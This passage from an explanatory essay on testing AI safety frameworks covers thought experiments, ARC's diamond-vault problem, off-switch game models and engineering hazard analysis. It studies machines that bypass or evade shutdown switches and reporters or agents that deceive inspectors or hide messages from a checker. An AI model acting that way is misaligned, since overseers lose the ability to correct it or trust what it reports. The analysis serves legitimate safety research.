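He also points out that thought experiments can contradict each other. In one, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. A rotor with twice the radius sweeps four times the area, so at half the rate of turning it moves 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, and the lift is still *mv*. Repeating this forever gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still holds up the helicopter. The second thought experiment starts with a small rotor that doesn't turn and so produces no lift. Doubling its size forever gives an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn and lifts nothing. Both thought experiments assume that what is true of every rotor in the series is also true of its limit, which need not be the case.

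Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, works through a mistake that is harder to see. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same length, and sends the rod drifting towards the slot at an angle. For an observer on the plate, the rod has shrunk and passes through, but an observer on the rod would seem to find that the slot has shrunk and the rod doesn't fit. Because these results contradict each other, a reader might conclude that nothing really shrinks. The mistake is to assume that the rod and slot are parallel for both observers. Once the observers account for the tilt between them, they agree that the rod passes. A reader who pictures the rod and slot as parallel is unlikely to notice that this is an assumption.

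Brown accepts that many thought experiments use background knowledge, but he makes an exception for a few, above all Galileo's. He argues that nobody collected new data to get from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, and that Galileo's theory isn't a truth of logic, because objects might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. (Two red balls tied together are no redder than one, so the contradiction would never arise.) He adds that the same argument defeats any theory on which speed rises with a quantity that adds up when bodies are joined, such as volume, and that this result goes far beyond what anyone has experienced. He concludes that a few thought experiments let people grasp laws of nature directly, by an intuition like the one the logician Kurt Gödel believed mathematicians have of sets.

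Norton replies that nobody could tell when such an intuition was working. The rod and slot case seems to destroy one theory and replace it with another, just as Brown's favoured cases do, but its result is wrong. Brown answers that people sensibly trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how sight works. But people quickly learn when sight fails, such as in poor light or at a distance, and Norton says they have no comparable way to learn when intuitions about laws fail.

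Norton's position seems stronger than Brown's, at least for a reader who has to decide whether to trust a particular case. For safety frameworks, the result would be much the same if Brown were right, because the rate at which a language model misreads account numbers isn't a law of nature, and nobody claims to intuit it.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that imagined cases can also expose faults in the concepts people use. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments*, he writes that such cases can show that nature does not fit earlier expectations and suggest how to revise both the expectations and the theory. One of his examples, as Norton reports it, is Galileo's argument that forced Aristotle's followers to separate average speed from speed at an instant. Norton does not dispute this, but says that plain argument can do it too. Bertrand Russell,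 for example, made mathematicians change their concept of a set by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would have to both be and not be a member of itself.

Kuhn's idea applies well to written cases about safety. Suppose a forger phones the company's manager, poses as a supplier, and persuades her to approve a payment to a new account. Under the framework's rules, the payment was authorised because the right person approved it, but the company has been robbed and would call it unauthorised. The designer can discover this conflict without measuring anything, and must resolve it before anyone can usefully count unauthorised payments.

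### Popper's rule for defenders

In "On the Use and Misuse of Imaginary Experiments", an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) examines how people use imagined cases in disputes. He presents Galileo's thought experiment with stones as the model of a critical use, which attacks a theory by describing a possibility that its author overlooked. A heuristic use explains or suggests an idea, as when someone imagines cutting a piece of gold into smaller and smaller parts and arrives at the idea of atoms. Popper considers both uses legitimate, and he does not object to using an imagined case simply as an illustration. He warns about what he calls the apologetic use, in which someone imagines a case to defend a theory.

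Popper warns that defenders may leave out whatever would cause them trouble, "carrying the analysis just as far as it serves one's purpose". Since all thought experiments simplify, he proposes that a person who argues from an imagined case should make only idealisations that help the opponent or that the opponent would accept.

Popper's example of keeping the rule is the French engineer Sadi Carnot's imaginary ideal heat engine. The theory is that an engine can do work only if heat passes from something hotter to something colder. Every idealisation in Carnot's engine, such as the absence of friction, makes it more efficient and so favours an opponent who believes an engine could work without this flow. If even this engine needs the flow of heat, the opponent can't object to the idealisations.

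Popper's example of breaking the rule is Niels Bohr's 1935 reply to Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who had imagined two particles that interact and then move far apart. By measuring one, a physicist can calculate the position or the momentum of the other without touching it. This challenged the view that quantum uncertainty arises because measuring a particle disturbs it. According to Popper, Bohr quietly switched to saying that the measurement interferes with the frame of reference, and he described an apparatus with a movable part to match. Popper replies that an instrument fixed to the original frame could measure the momentum equally well, so the movable part wasn't essential. The rule doesn't depend on whether Popper was right about Bohr. Since the 1970s, physicists have run experiments on separated particles and ruled out the kind of local theory that Einstein favoured,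 a question that neither side could have settled by argument in 1935.

The rule is easy to apply to the invoice framework. A critic imagines a forger who first gets the supplier's record changed and then sends an invoice that matches it. If the defender answers "assume the records are accurate", that idealisation helps the defender, so the critic needn't accept it unless accurate records were a stated condition from the start. The defender would do better to concede as much as possible, giving the forger a flawless document, a copy of the company's rules and a hundred attempts, and then show that the forger still doesn't get paid because someone calls the supplier on a number the forger can't change.

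Favourable scenarios in framework papers mostly begin as illustrations, which Popper allows. They become what he calls apologetic when an author offers them as a reason to believe that the framework works. Readers should then ask whether each simplification helps the framework or its critics.

### Why one failure can outweigh many successes

Some claims about safety frameworks are universal. "This framework prevents every unauthorised payment, provided that the supplier records are accurate" has this form:

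for every possible situation *s*: if the stated conditions hold in *s*, failure X does not occur in *s*

A single counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which the conditions hold and X occurs anyway, refutes the claim. An invented one will do, because the claim covers situations that haven't happened yet as well as those that have. (Mathematicians refute a proposed theorem in the same way.)

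A favourable case is a situation in which the conditions hold and X doesn't occur. Ten favourable cases are compatible with the claim, but they don't rule out an eleventh situation in which the framework fails. Favourable cases could prove the claim only if together they covered every possibility, which is rarely practical. If an invoice can vary in just 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether the supplier is new and whether the amount is under the approval limit, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Ten cases cover less than 0.01 per cent of them, and real invoices vary in many more ways.

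A defender who meets a counterexample can add a condition to the claim. For example, a claim about every unauthorised payment can be limited to cases where the records are accurate and nobody deceives the manager, so that the phone call no longer refutes it. This is honest if the claim states the new conditions, which users need to know. But somebody else must then make sure that each condition holds. A company that has to guarantee accurate records and managers who can't be deceived may end up doing most of what the framework was supposed to do.

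A counterexample refutes a framework only if the situation it describes is really possible. Popper notes that Einstein showed one of Popper's imaginary experiments to be impossible in principle under quantum theory. With AI systems, it can be hard to tell what is possible. A critic might imagine that the paying agent hides a message in its payment request, which the checker reads as an instruction to approve. Whether two particular models could do this without training depends on the models, so until somebody tries it, the mechanism is a concern that deserves a test. The changed supplier record, by contrast, is a definite refutation, because everyone knows that people can alter records.

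A single counterexample also can't refute a claim that failures become rarer. Suppose the company lost 40 payments to forgers last year and 15 this year with the checker in place. Any one of the 15 losses refutes the claim that the checker prevents every forgery, but all 15 together are consistent with the claim that it prevents at least half. Many authors make the weaker claim, often wisely, but they then need evidence about frequencies, which neither they nor their critics can get by inventing cases.

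The difference between the two kinds of claim shrinks when someone is attacking the system on purpose. A staff mistake that slips past the checker once in ten thousand payments may stay that rare, but a forger who discovers an equally rare gap will aim for it every time and may tell others. A single counterexample that an attacker could repeat at will is therefore a reason to doubt even a modest claim about how much a framework reduces losses.

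### Builders and breakers

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, made searching for counterexamples a research method. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC describe an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions, and people choose actions by judging the predicted footage. A thief might take the diamond and put a convincing picture in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations could contain the information that the diamond is gone even though the footage looks fine. The problem is how to train the system to report that information.

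ARC's researchers evaluate training methods through a two-player game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker describes a scenario in which it fails. The scenario has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to be probable. The builder then either argues that the scenario couldn't happen or changes the proposal, and the breaker tries again.

In one exchange, the builder proposes adding a reporter, a component that takes in the system's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they are certain of the answer. The breaker replies that two different reporters would answer every training case correctly: one that translates what the internal state represents, and one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers are identical in training because the person is always right. They differ only in the cases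 where the reporter is needed, when the footage fools people.

The builder might respond by favouring simpler reporters, hoping that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. The breaker answers that the system may represent the vault in terms so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated. This refutes the claim that the training guarantees an honest reporter, and it requires no experiment. The reader only has to accept that both reporters are possible and fit the training data equally well, whereas the forged invoice story requires the reader to accept that a component actually performs well.

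In early 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders by offering prizes for proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000. Another 24 entries received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. ARC reported that several contained ideas or counterexamples new to its researchers, but most explored approaches the researchers had already considered.

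That outcome is informative in a way that a collection of favourable scenarios isn't, because the people proposing solutions wanted to win and the people judging them were looking for failures. It doesn't show that the problem is insoluble. If a proposal had survived, that would have meant only that these breakers hadn't found a counterexample in the time they spent. The method is strict by design. A breaker needs only one plausible exception, so the method can reject training that would nearly always produce an honest reporter. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces each kind of reporter. ARC's later research has been largely mathematical, and looks for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does.

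### Comparing proposals by argument

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used reasoning to compare proposals that nobody could yet test at full scale. He asked the same four questions about each. Would people like the result if the system pursued the objective it was trained on (outer alignment)? Does the training produce a system that pursues that objective (inner alignment)? Could a leading developer train the system this way without losing its lead? Would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for? The last two questions rule out doing nothing, which Hubinger calls quite safe but unhelpful.

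The first proposal rewards AI agents for cooperation and honesty in a simulated environment, then has people use tools to inspect the agents' inner workings. Hubinger thinks this inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learnt a rough substitute for the intended goal. He doubts it would catch one that was actively deceiving the inspectors, since the tools would have to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. He also says the agents might learn to cooperate with one another but not with people.

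Another proposal trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and repeats this as the model improves. A person assisted by an earlier version of the model periodically inspects the new one. Hubinger reasons that, in the limit, the training would produce something like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, and that its safety would depend on who those people were and what they did. The success of the inspections would depend on how good the tools are compared with a deceptive model's ability to hide.

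Many of his verdicts have this conditional form. They rule out less than ARC's game does, but a researcher can learn from them which facts matter most for each proposal, and therefore what to test first. Asking the same questions about every proposal also makes it harder for an advocate to discuss only those on which a proposal does well. Hubinger warns that he chose which version of each proposal to analyse and that its inventors might describe it differently, so an objection to his version may not apply to theirs. He later assessed a twelfth proposal, which uses a form of market, in the same way. Other researchers have since run experiments on debate between AI systems, one of the original eleven.

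### Trying to write the story in which a policy works

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a test for larger plans, such as what a government should do as AI becomes more capable than people. The group, which wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group considers being unable to write one "a big red flag", but says that writing one isn't enough to show that the policy is good. It compares the story to the blueprint a construction firm submits with a bid, which a client may reasonably demand without promising to award the contract.

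One of the group's examples concerns making AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company has to decide whether to keep using a system it can't be sure is safe, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The group asks what liability would change at that point and finds little. It accepts that a supporter of liability might have a different danger in mind, such as criminals misusing AI, in which case the two sides can at least argue about which future is more likely.

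Writers can always make a bad policy succeed by having everyone in the story behave well. The AI Futures Project therefore tells them to keep asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each country, company and official has already done whatever best serves its own interests. This test works much like Popper's rule, because writers must give the policy's opponents their best moves. An author who applied it to the invoice framework would have to let the forger read the rules and let a busy manager approve payments without looking at them.

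The red flag is still weaker evidence than a counterexample, because anyone can inspect a counterexample and decide whether it is possible. Someone who says they can't write a good story may have found a flaw in the policy or may just lack imagination, and others can't tell which without trying to write one themselves. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that readers may argue over details that don't matter, busy officials may not have time for a long narrative, and writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. The biggest risk, in its view, is that people will prepare for one future, when even the best guess may be unlikely.

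The group's use of the test has changed at least one plan. While drafting a scenario about what the American government should do, it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It then realised that each side would need a way to check the other's compliance, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and says this changed its current policy priorities. Nobody seems to have compared policies that went through such scrutiny with similar ones that didn't, so how often it improves them is unknown.

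The AI Futures Project suggests that, for a measure meant to solve only part of a problem, the author start with the future they actually expect and add the measure to it. If the measure makes no difference there, the author should look for a future in which it does, then ask how likely that future is and how much of the original story had to change to reach it.

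## Formal models and proofs

Written scenarios leave many assumptions unstated, so two readers can disagree about a scenario without finding out which assumption they disagree on. In a formal model, the author uses mathematics to define the possible situations, the choices open to each participant and the value of each outcome. The author may then be able to prove that a result holds in every situation the definitions allow. A reader who rejects the result has to identify a definition they dispute or a mistake in the proof.

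A proof's conclusion is certain only if its assumptions hold, and checking them, which is part of conceptual validation, often requires measurement. In the off-switch game, for example, researchers have changed the assumptions since 2016 and worked out how this affects the result.

### The off-switch game

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a machine tries to get the best result for a person but isn't sure how much the person would value a particular action. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

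Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine can still take every good action, and the person stops only actions that it would be better off not taking.

Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4 (these numbers are invented). Its choices are worth:

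acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*:

waiting: 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the machine does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

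The limit on *e* becomes stricter as the machine becomes more confident. If the machine assigns the action a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The person's error rate must therefore be lower than the probability the machine assigns to its own action being wrong. The last column below shows how many decisions in a row a person would have to get right in a test before an observer could be 95 per cent confident that *e* was under the limit.

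| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Limit on *e* | Correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% | 299 |

A machine that is certain the action is good will bypass anyone who ever makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds a similar result when the person first communicates a preference to the machine. If the person reasons imperfectly, the machine leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and not always then.

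The theorem does not determine *e*, so researchers have to measure how often people wrongly approve or block a machine's proposals under real working conditions. A manager who reviews 200 payments a day probably makes more mistakes than one who reviews five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake, which sounds reasonable but also needs checking. (A single value of *e* is enough here because the action always gains or loses 10.) The machine chooses according to its own estimate of *e*, so a very reliable manager is no protection if the machine underestimates her reliability.

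### A machine with a mistake in its goals

In the original game, the machine doesn't know what the action is worth, but its beliefs about the possibilities are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a machine learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour.)

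In Carey's example, a risky route is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe route is worth 1. The person knows which value is right and can advise the machine. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates +54 instead of −50. The faulty machine is still uncertain which of its two values is right, but both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so it takes the risky route whatever the person recommends. Giving the person an off switch that the machine can ignore makes no difference. The −50 outcome happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the person can expect to gain from all the other cases.

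Carey then considers a machine that is hard-coded to obey the switch. The person can order the safe route and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works, it takes that route. Carey tries rewarding the machine for shutting down. With a large reward, the machines without a fault shut down too, and nobody gains anything. With a reward exactly equal to the machine's expected loss, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch leaves the machine slightly worse off or slightly better off, as it might be if it could reuse the switch's parts.

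The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply to a machine with the wrong beliefs, so none of this shows a mistake in their proof. But people want an off switch mainly for when something else has failed, which may be the machine's goals. Carey therefore argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on much less, such as one small verified module working correctly. His argument is a numerical counterexample, though its one-in-ten error rate is only an assumption.

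### A person who knows less than the machine

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the machine's goals correct and the person perfectly rational, but drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code, which is either legacy code that works on 1.0 or modern code that works on 2.0, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

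| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of 1 over all four cases. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The machine then bypasses the person half the time, even though both want the same thing and she never makes a mistake.

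Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But giving the person more information doesn't always make the machine defer more. In another version of the example, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit, the best plan is for the machine to ask every time. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for it to run one type of code without asking, so that she can infer the code is the other type whenever it asks. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine consults her less. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the machine less information makes it defer less.

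Bypassing the person isn't necessarily bad in these examples, since it gives her a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, and that a person might reasonably want to be asked. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that both sides want the same outcome. They also say they don't know whether such examples are common in the real world.

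*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of values for a machine in an adapted version of the partially observable game. It claims that these values are enough to guarantee corrigibility in that game, meaning that the machine lets people correct it or shut it down. Researchers have to train and test a real system to find out whether training can give it those values.

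### Proofs about models and claims about the world

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof can never completely guarantee a program's performance, although computer scientists had hoped to prove programs correct as mathematicians prove theorems. He reasoned that a proof can establish what an algorithm does on an abstract machine, but a program running on a physical computer is a causal process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. Suppose someone proves that the invoice checker never releases a payment to an account missing from the supplier's record. The company could still lose money if a memory chip fails or a forger gets the record changed.

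Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists, some of whom replied that nobody had claimed to prove anything about the hardware. That seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but a company that reads "proven safe" in a brochure may not know that the proof doesn't cover the hardware.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) made a broader argument about computer models of natural systems, such as groundwater, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. These systems are open, meaning that some of what affects them is unknown or missing from the model. Even if a model's predictions match the data, another model might match them equally well, or two errors might have cancelled out. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that observations can partly confirm such a model but never establish that it is true. They objected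 to calling it validated, a word Sargent uses for the weaker claim that a model is accurate enough for its purpose.

A payment office is also an open system. The off-switch game has one person with two possible responses, whereas a real manager can be ill, bribed, or in a hurry. But this argument also counts against relying on tests alone, because ten thousand fake invoices leave out some of what will happen to the company. It is therefore no reason to run tests instead of attempting proofs.

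### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to put proofs at the centre of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. In some designs, a gatekeeper checks the AI system's outputs and releases only those that come with a valid proof.

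The guarantee is defined relative to the world model, so its advocates already accept Fetzer's point. They reply that the model doesn't have to be complete or exact, as long as it is broad enough to cover whatever could really happen. In the off-switch example, a company doesn't need to know *e* exactly. If it can establish that the person errs at most 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth at least 4. Advocates also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. They add that tests can't cover every input, and that written assumptions can at least be inspected.

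Critics doubt that a model can be both cautious enough and useful when people are involved. A model in which the manager might approve anything at any time is cautious, but nobody can use it to prove that a system relying on her approval is safe. Some critics also ask why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring. It seems to need monitoring because the model might be wrong, so the word "guaranteed" would mislead most readers. Some advocates accept that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safe conversation formally. This concession is important because many of the dangers people fear from advanced AI involve persuading or deceiving someone.

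*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This mathematical limit means that the verifier will fail to certify some safe actions, not that it will approve dangerous ones. A gatekeeper that blocks everything without a proof would therefore remain safe with respect to its model, but would also block some harmless actions.

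The best evidence for the approach comes from ordinary software. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), a research programme's updated thesis, cites HACMS, an American defence project in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take specialists a lot of time, but AI is reducing the work. Google DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in those parts, but a pass was not guaranteed. When the researchers gave them older versions with known flaws, the agents identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

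Ammann directs the programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme has a budget of £59 million. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, which reduced the need to develop specialised models for the work. ARIA moved £18 million from developing those models to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme concentrates on cybersecurity.

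ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical industries. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use AI can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.) The plan depended on an assumption about which systems companies would release, and that assumption, rather than any theorem, turned out to be wrong.

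ARIA's 2026 call for proposals offered funding to teams that build and verify security-critical components and to teams that attack them. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check carefully. If a specification leaves out a hazard, the system can still cause that harm even when the proof is valid, so somebody has to search for missing hazards in another way.

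## Structured hazard analysis, and how its assumptions fared in service

Since the 1960s, engineers in dangerous industries have used written procedures to look for hazards they may have overlooked. Like someone writing an illustrative scenario, they imagine situations, but they can't freely choose which ones because the procedure lists questions to ask about every part of the design. Anyone who reads the record can see which questions they skipped, which makes the procedures useful for supporting claims of coverage.

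### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a design one part at a time. According to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, the chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, and the first guide followed in 1977. As Mocellin explains in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022), people from several disciplines combine guide words with the system's parameters to find ways it could deviate from its designers' intentions. For a pipe, "more flow" means too much liquid, and "reverse flow" means liquid running backwards. The team then discusses the causes and consequences of each deviation.

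The guide words also work on the payments in the invoice framework:

| Guide word | Deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent doesn't pay | An unpaid supplier stops delivering |
| More | The agent pays too much | It misses a decimal point and pays £4,500 instead of £45.00 |
| As well as | The agent pays and does something else | It also sends the supplier's bank details to a stranger who asked for them |
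| Reverse | The money goes the wrong way | The document is a credit note, so the supplier owes the company |
| Other than | The agent pays someone else | The invoice is forged |

The author's story covers only the last row. A credit note comes from the real supplier and may show the right account number, so a checker that only compares account numbers would approve the payment. A designer thinking about forgers could easily overlook this, but a team that has to work out what "reverse payment" might mean has a better chance of noticing it. However, if nobody on the team has worked in accounts, they may dismiss the phrase because they think payments can't go backwards.

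### STPA

The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to deal with accidents in which no component breaks. In such an accident, every component may meet its specification, but a person or machine gives a command that is wrong for the situation.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the invoice framework, the company could pay someone it doesn't owe, or fail to pay an honest supplier. The analysts then draw a control diagram showing who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The agent submits payments, the checker releases or holds them, the manager approves the large ones, and clerks maintain the supplier records that the checker reads.

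For each order in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. They call each dangerous combination of an order and its circumstances an unsafe control action. Here are the results for the checker's two orders:

| How the order could be unsafe | "Release this payment" | "Hold this payment" |
|---|---|---|
| The checker doesn't give it when needed | An honest supplier goes unpaid | The company pays a forged invoice |
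| The checker gives it when it shouldn't | The company pays a forged invoice | An honest supplier goes unpaid |
| The checker gives it too early or too late | The facts change between the release and the payment | The money has already gone |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because a release happens at one moment | The hold lapses before anyone investigates |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the checker examines invoices as they arrive, but the company sends all its payments on Friday. On Monday, the checker matches an invoice to the supplier's record and releases the payment. On Wednesday, a clerk discovers that the supplier is a sham and deletes the record. On Friday, the payment system still sends the money because the checker has already released the payment.

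In this example, the checker compared the accounts correctly, the clerk corrected the record, and the payment system sent the released payment. The company lost money because nothing connected the clerk's correction to the payments waiting in the queue. The author's story left out this hazard because it had the check and the payment happen at almost the same time. The company could require a second check on Friday or cancel every waiting payment to a supplier whose record changes, and an engineer could test either rule.

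The result depends on how completely the analysts draw the diagram. If they forget that clerks can also pay invoices by hand, they won't ask about those payments. The table also doesn't show how often each problem would occur, or whether the second check would catch enough problems to be worth the delay.

### ATAM

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, takes its scenarios from a system's users, managers, maintenance staff and other stakeholders. They describe situations the system should handle, preferably with a measurable response, and vote on which matter most. An evaluation team then goes through the highest-ranked scenarios with the architect to see how the design would respond. The team records risks, and any trade-offs in which a decision improves one quality at the expense of another.

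A clerk at the invoice company might propose a scenario in which 2,000 invoices arrive on the last day of the month and must all be paid by five o'clock. The architect could answer that the checker will work through them overnight as they come in, leaving only the payments for the afternoon. But a security officer might have proposed a scenario in which a supplier reports a fraud at noon. A longer gap between check and payment makes it easier to meet the clerk's deadline but harder to satisfy the security officer, so the evaluators would record the length of the gap as a trade-off.

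A framework's author has less control over an ATAM evaluation than over a scenario they wrote themselves, because other people choose the hard cases. However, the participants vote based on what worries them, so a danger that none of them has met may get no votes. Companies also don't include potential attackers, such as forgers, among the participants.

### How many hazards the methods find

These procedures are also proposals for making systems safer, so they need their own evidence. Researchers have compared the methods' findings with real accidents, and have compared different teams' analyses of the same system.

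Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. They considered four methods, including HAZOP, and judged which of the factors behind each incident an analysis of the whole plant would have identified. They judged that it would have identified 55 per cent of the factors overall, with 66 per cent of physical factors, 49 per cent of human factors and 33 per cent of management and information factors. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnoses of the state of the process were among the hardest factors to identify.

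Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what analysts would have found, so hindsight may have made some hazards look easier to predict than they were. The results also come from industrial plants in the 1980s, so the percentages may not apply to AI systems. Still, the low figure for management and information is worrying for AI governance frameworks, which consist largely of approvals, records and reporting lines.

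In his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas compared independent analyses of the same object and checked the methods' results against actual accidents. He found that the analyses produced much valuable information but missed some contributors to accidents. He attributed many of the omissions to the search procedures, which he thought were closer to rules of thumb than to algorithms.

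*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports some of Suokas's results. HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards it was designed to look for, and 71 per cent of those that appeared in accident reports. Only one of three experiments had an analyst or team that found every hazard identified in the study. When Suokas also counted the deviations and underlying conditions that could lead to accidents, the share found fell as low as 50 per cent. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

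Caseley and colleagues compared two contractors that the British Ministry of Defence was paying to develop competing designs for the same equipment, with the same user requirements and safety standard. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from earlier projects. On three tasks related to identifying hazards, one spent 344 hours and the other 350. Independent auditors compared the contractors' lists of hazards halfway through this phase and at the end, and the second auditor didn't see the first one's results.

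To estimate how many hazards both teams had missed, Caseley and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals:

estimated total = hazards on list 1 × hazards on list 2 ÷ hazards on both lists

If the second team finds half the hazards on the first team's list, for example, it has probably found about half of all the hazards.

| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | On at least one list | Estimated total |
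|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The midpoint figures leave out optional features that the customer later dropped. Counting those features, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, but still only 22 were on both lists.

By the end, each contractor had found roughly 85 to 88 per cent of the estimated total. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may have come from the process maturing. Some of it could also have come from the second auditor being more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard. Even then, some of the hazards that only one contractor listed were ordinary ones, such as excessive vibration for one and inadequate ventilation for the other.

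The teams also judged how bad each hazard could be, and agreed on 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two of the 35, one team rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained much of this disagreement. For instance, one contractor used more toxic materials.

The estimated total is probably too low if some hazards are easier to find than others. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look nearly complete. A hazard that no engineer would think of has no effect on the calculation. Two groups could apply the same formula to an AI safety framework. A small overlap would be a clear warning that their lists were incomplete, but a large one could mean that both groups had missed the same hazards.

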